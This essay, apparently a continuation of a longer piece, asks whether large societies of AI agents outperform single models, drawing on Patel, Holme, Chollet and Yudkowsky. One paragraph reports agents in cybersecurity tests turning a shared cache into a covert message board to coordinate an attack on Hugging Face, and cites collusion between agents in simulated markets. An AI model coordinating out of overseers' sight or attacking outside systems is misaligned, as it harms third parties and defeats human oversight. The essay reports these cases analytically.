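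In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps. It also came to question itself and disagree with itself more often, although it was not rewarded for doing so. It rarely reconciled the competing views. The model had already learned from human text, which contains plenty of dialogue, so the training may have strengthened a familiar style rather than led the model to discover debate on its own.

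In the most convincing experiment, the researchers prepared models for this training by first training some copies on correct solutions written as dialogues and others on correct solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of the later training, the dialogue group scored 38 per cent and the monologue group 28. With a small Llama model, the scores were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. The dialogue format clearly helped these models learn, but they were small and the puzzles simple. A Qwen model without this preparation eventually caught up with the one that had learned from dialogues.

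If one model can get the benefits of debate by arguing with itself, adding other agents helps less. This is consistent with the tests in which a single agent, allowed to write as much as a team of nine, achieved about four fifths of the team's average gain. The study therefore supports the view that advanced AI will be one very capable model at least as much as the view that it will be a society of agents.

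### Could collective stupidity cancel the gains?

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post replying to Evans and colleagues, the network scientist Petter Holme argues that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He suggests that intelligence may have outweighed stupidity in bringing humanity to its present knowledge, but that the two may now be in balance. Agents that learned from people would then reach the same limit. As evidence that collective intelligence does not scale well, he cites the falling returns on science spending.

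Returns are falling, but this doesn't show that the forces balance. Research can produce less per person and still add to knowledge every year, as it has for decades. Holme presents the balance only as a possibility and says nobody yet knows which account is right.

Holme's other objection is stronger. AI systems began as models of humans, but developers may optimise them in ways that make them less and less like people, and arguments from human society would then stop applying. The objection applies equally to his own worry, since machines need not share the causes of human folly. Holme admits he uses the analogy too and recommends that both sides give it up. The alternative is to ask how each difference between people and AI agents would change the returns to a larger group.

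### How a society of copies would differ

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), bases the optimistic case on how AIs differ from people. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs at least as capable as people. It could copy its best engineer a million times, or replace every middle manager with a copy of the chief executive. A central AI would absorb everything the copies learned. Patel is only 25 per cent confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

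Copying a model exactly makes large groups cheaper per member. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each copy costs $10,000 a year to run. In the first year, a thousand copies cost about $1 million each, and a million copies cost $11,000 each. A human organisation often has to hire less suitable people as it expands, whereas the millionth copy is as good as the first. Copying therefore raises output per dollar, but it only keeps output per member from falling.

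Copying also removes one reason for having a large population. Patel cites Henrich's work on collective brains to argue that AI firms will be inventive because their populations will be enormous. But if copying is perfect, the typical loss α in Henrich's model is zero and the critical population size is exp(−0.577), about 0.56, so a single copy can preserve a skill. Extra copies can still find improvements, but the gain per generation grows only with the logarithm of their number, and only if they try different things.

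**Direct transfer of learning** between copies of an AI system could make total output grow faster than the number of copies. People spend years learning what others already know. If 1,000 copies each spent a day on different work and then shared everything they learned, each would have 1,000 days of experience. If output per copy rose with the 0.1 power of experience, total output would grow with the number of copies raised to an exponent b of 1.1. The gain depends on the copies having different experiences and on a way to combine them without losing much. Today's agents mostly share what they learn by writing it down for others to read, which is slower and loses detail.

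Faster communication lets a team grow larger before coordination takes up all its time. If members needed one second a week with each colleague instead of ten minutes, the limit would be about 144,000 members instead of 241. But it can also make agents agree too early. Patel expects future AI copies to exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication, but adds in a footnote that having to put an idea into a few words may usefully force an agent to work out what matters.

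**Speed** has an advantage over numbers. In the ideas equation, 100 times as many researchers make discoveries 100^λ times as fast, or 10 times if λ is 0.5. If everything in a research programme ran 100 times as fast, including the experiments, discoveries would come 100 times as fast whatever the value of λ. Each researcher could still see one result before choosing the next question, whereas researchers working at the same time have to choose their questions before seeing each other's results. Speeding up only the thinking would help less, because experimental steps such as growing a cell culture for a week would take as long as before.

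**Common goals** would reduce the losses from people slacking or pursuing their own careers. Patel expects no conflict of interest between an AI firm's managers and its workers, but he expects the conflict between the AIs, who know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing, to be worse. He also accepts the writer Gwern Branwen's point that internal planning needs an outside check, such as profit and loss, because a firm whose members share one vision may not notice that it is wrong.

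Agents can also organise around goals that nobody intended. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, some agents were assigning tasks and others had divided into separate workstreams. This supports the view that agents organise easily, but the value of a more effective organisation depends on its aims. The paper also cites simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between agents from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, while instructing the agents not to collude gave no reliable improvement.

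Shared weights lower the returns to adding copies of a model when the group relies on its members making different mistakes. In one case, thirty copies of a small model were worth fewer than two independent ones. Shared weights matter less when the copies do separate jobs or a reliable checker is available.

**Loss of variety** limits invention in a similar way. According to Asaria and colleagues, only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas (5 per cent) in one study of language models were not duplicates. If a model chose at random from 200 equally likely ideas, its first 200 attempts would produce about 126 of them, and its next 3,800 would add only the remaining 74. A larger population of such models would mostly repeat the same ideas unless its members had different information, training or experience.

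### Designing a society to stay varied

Asaria and colleagues have tried to solve this problem with institutions. Their system has about ten thousand agents, including a few hundred lead researchers who can each direct about a hundred others. Some leads avoid popular approaches, some extend promising results and others try to refute them. They compete for a limited budget of computing power, and three AI judges score each proposal separately. Labs share their results at periodic conferences, so that the population doesn't immediately copy whichever lab is ahead. A human decides which topics to invite proposals on and how much to spend, but does not assign work.

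The human asked the agents to improve the initial training of language models but did not name a technique. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing power by growing a large model from a smaller trained one. Other labs in the system tested a central claim behind the result and did not all agree.

Evans and colleagues argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, and Asaria and colleagues have made an early attempt to do so. They have not yet shown that the institutions helped, because they have not compared them with an unorganised group or a central planner using the same computing power. They cite a smaller test in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents on the same budget. In their own system, the labs converged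 on growing models even though the first call for proposals left the method open. The labs may have converged because this was the best idea available, or because they lacked variety.

### Can many weaker minds replace a stronger one?

Bostrom distinguished collective superintelligence from quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He compared the difference in quality to that between humans and chimpanzees or elephants, a gap that adding more elephants would not close. He thought that either kind of superintelligence could eventually build the other. A large collective might therefore produce a better mind even if it could never match one directly.

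In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed and voted on each move. Four strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the result as evidence that human brains do not combine efficiently. The crowd had thousands of times as much brain matter as Kasparov, and Yudkowsky attributes its loss to the slowness of human speech.

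In this game, numbers did not make up for a difference in skill. The result is weaker evidence of how the World team's strength depended on its size, because nobody played the same game with ten voters or ten million. The team held out far longer than most of its members could have alone, so pooling probably helped. But the advisers may have contributed most of the improvement, and faster communication would not necessarily have helped voters who could not tell a brilliant move from a plausible one.

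A simple model shows when quantity can replace quality. Suppose the quality of a weaker model's attempts follows a normal distribution, and a perfect checker can identify the best one. The table gives the average number of attempts the model needs before one is as good as a stronger model's typical attempt:

| Stronger model's lead, in standard deviations | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 44 |
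| 3 | 740 |
| 4 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million |

Extra copies can easily make up for a small gap in ability, but the number needed rises faster and faster as the gap grows. Without a good checker, even a small gap may be impossible to close. Members who build on one another's partial solutions could do better than the figures in the table, but only if they can recognise which ones are worth keeping.

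### Chollet's argument from friction

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, agrees with Evans and colleagues that human intelligence is largely collective but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about its future. In a 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length, Chollet argued that an individual brain is one module in a larger system of books, tools, institutions and other people. He argued that just as no person could design a human-level AI alone, no single AI will be able to design a better one alone. In his view, civilisation already improves its own intelligence, and better AI will join that process without causing an intelligence explosion.

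Chollet argues that systems get harder to improve as they grow, because improving one part leaves another as the bottleneck. He adds that smarter parts are harder to coordinate and that researchers need longer training as knowledge expands. He concludes that science advances at a roughly linear pace even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a similar example from chess, where computer players' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially.

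Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1. At 400 points the odds are 10 to 1, and at 800 they are 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chollet's claim about science has the same problem, because there is no agreed unit for scientific progress.

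Yudkowsky and Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reply that civilisation has already grown exponentially, and Yudkowsky points to world economic output. But growth can be exponential despite considerable friction, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. Chollet is right that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion, but one could still happen if AI can expand research effort much faster than human populations ever did.

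Yudkowsky also objects to inferring what one system can do from what one person can do. Over centuries, people built up knowledge of the board game Go that no individual could have reinvented. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. This is a good counterexample to the claim that one system can never outdo what a civilisation has built up. But the rules of Go determine exactly who won, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer. Designing a drug or a better AI requires experiments that cost money and take time, so the friction Chollet describes could matter much more there.

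Chollet has since described intelligence as how efficiently a system converts information into skill, and says this efficiency has an upper limit. Towell quotes him in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* as comparing improvements in intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Towell accepts that intelligence is not a single number like height but thinks the rest of the comparison is mostly wrong. If Chollet is right and future models get close to the limit, further gains would have to come from more agents, better tools or better organisation.

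### How much would extra AI researchers help?

The dispute between Chollet and Yudkowsky depends partly on λ, the parallelisation exponent. No one has yet measured λ well for AI researchers, so forecasters have to rely on data from human research, tests of small agent teams and judgement, all of which are poor substitutes.

Pooled estimates for human research suggest that λ is well below 1. The exponent of 0.5 for the speed of a nine-agent team comes from set tasks rather than open research. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, because their experiments would still need computing power. He also guessed that giving the same researchers 1,000 times as much computing power would speed it up at most fivefold.

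These guesses correspond to exponents of log 50 / log 1,000, or 0.57, for researchers' speed and at most 0.23 for computing power. They are illustrations from 2017, not measurements. The exponent for extra researchers should be no higher than 0.57, because one researcher working 1,000 times faster can do anything 1,000 ordinary researchers could do in the same time, without having to coordinate with anyone.

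The main source of disagreement is whether computing power grows with the number of researchers. Someone who assumes both grow together will expect a far higher λ than someone who holds computing power fixed. In Asaria and colleagues' system, the lead researchers submitted about 150 proposals, but the budget covered only a few tens of projects. More researchers would have produced more proposals but no more experiments. They might still have helped if some of their proposals were better, but much less than if the budget had grown too.

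Estimates of λ also depend on how alike the researchers are. People who think AI researchers will reason like copies of one person expect a lot of duplicated work and a low λ. Those who think the AIs will divide up the field, share every result at once and avoid repeating failed experiments can reasonably expect a higher λ than for humans, who often don't know what a rival laboratory has already tried.

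Deciding whom to count is also difficult. Asaria and colleagues' ten thousand researchers include the leads who choose questions and the agents who carry out the work. Doubling the leads might add new lines of research, while doubling the agents might only finish existing projects sooner, so the two changes could give quite different values of λ.

Their system could provide a direct estimate. An experimenter could run it on the same problem with 50, 100 and 200 lead researchers, first with a fixed computing budget and then with a budget proportional to their number. The fixed budget would show how much extra researchers add when experiments are scarce, and the proportional budget would show how much they add when computing per researcher stays constant. Each size would need several runs so that a single lucky discovery didn't decide the result.
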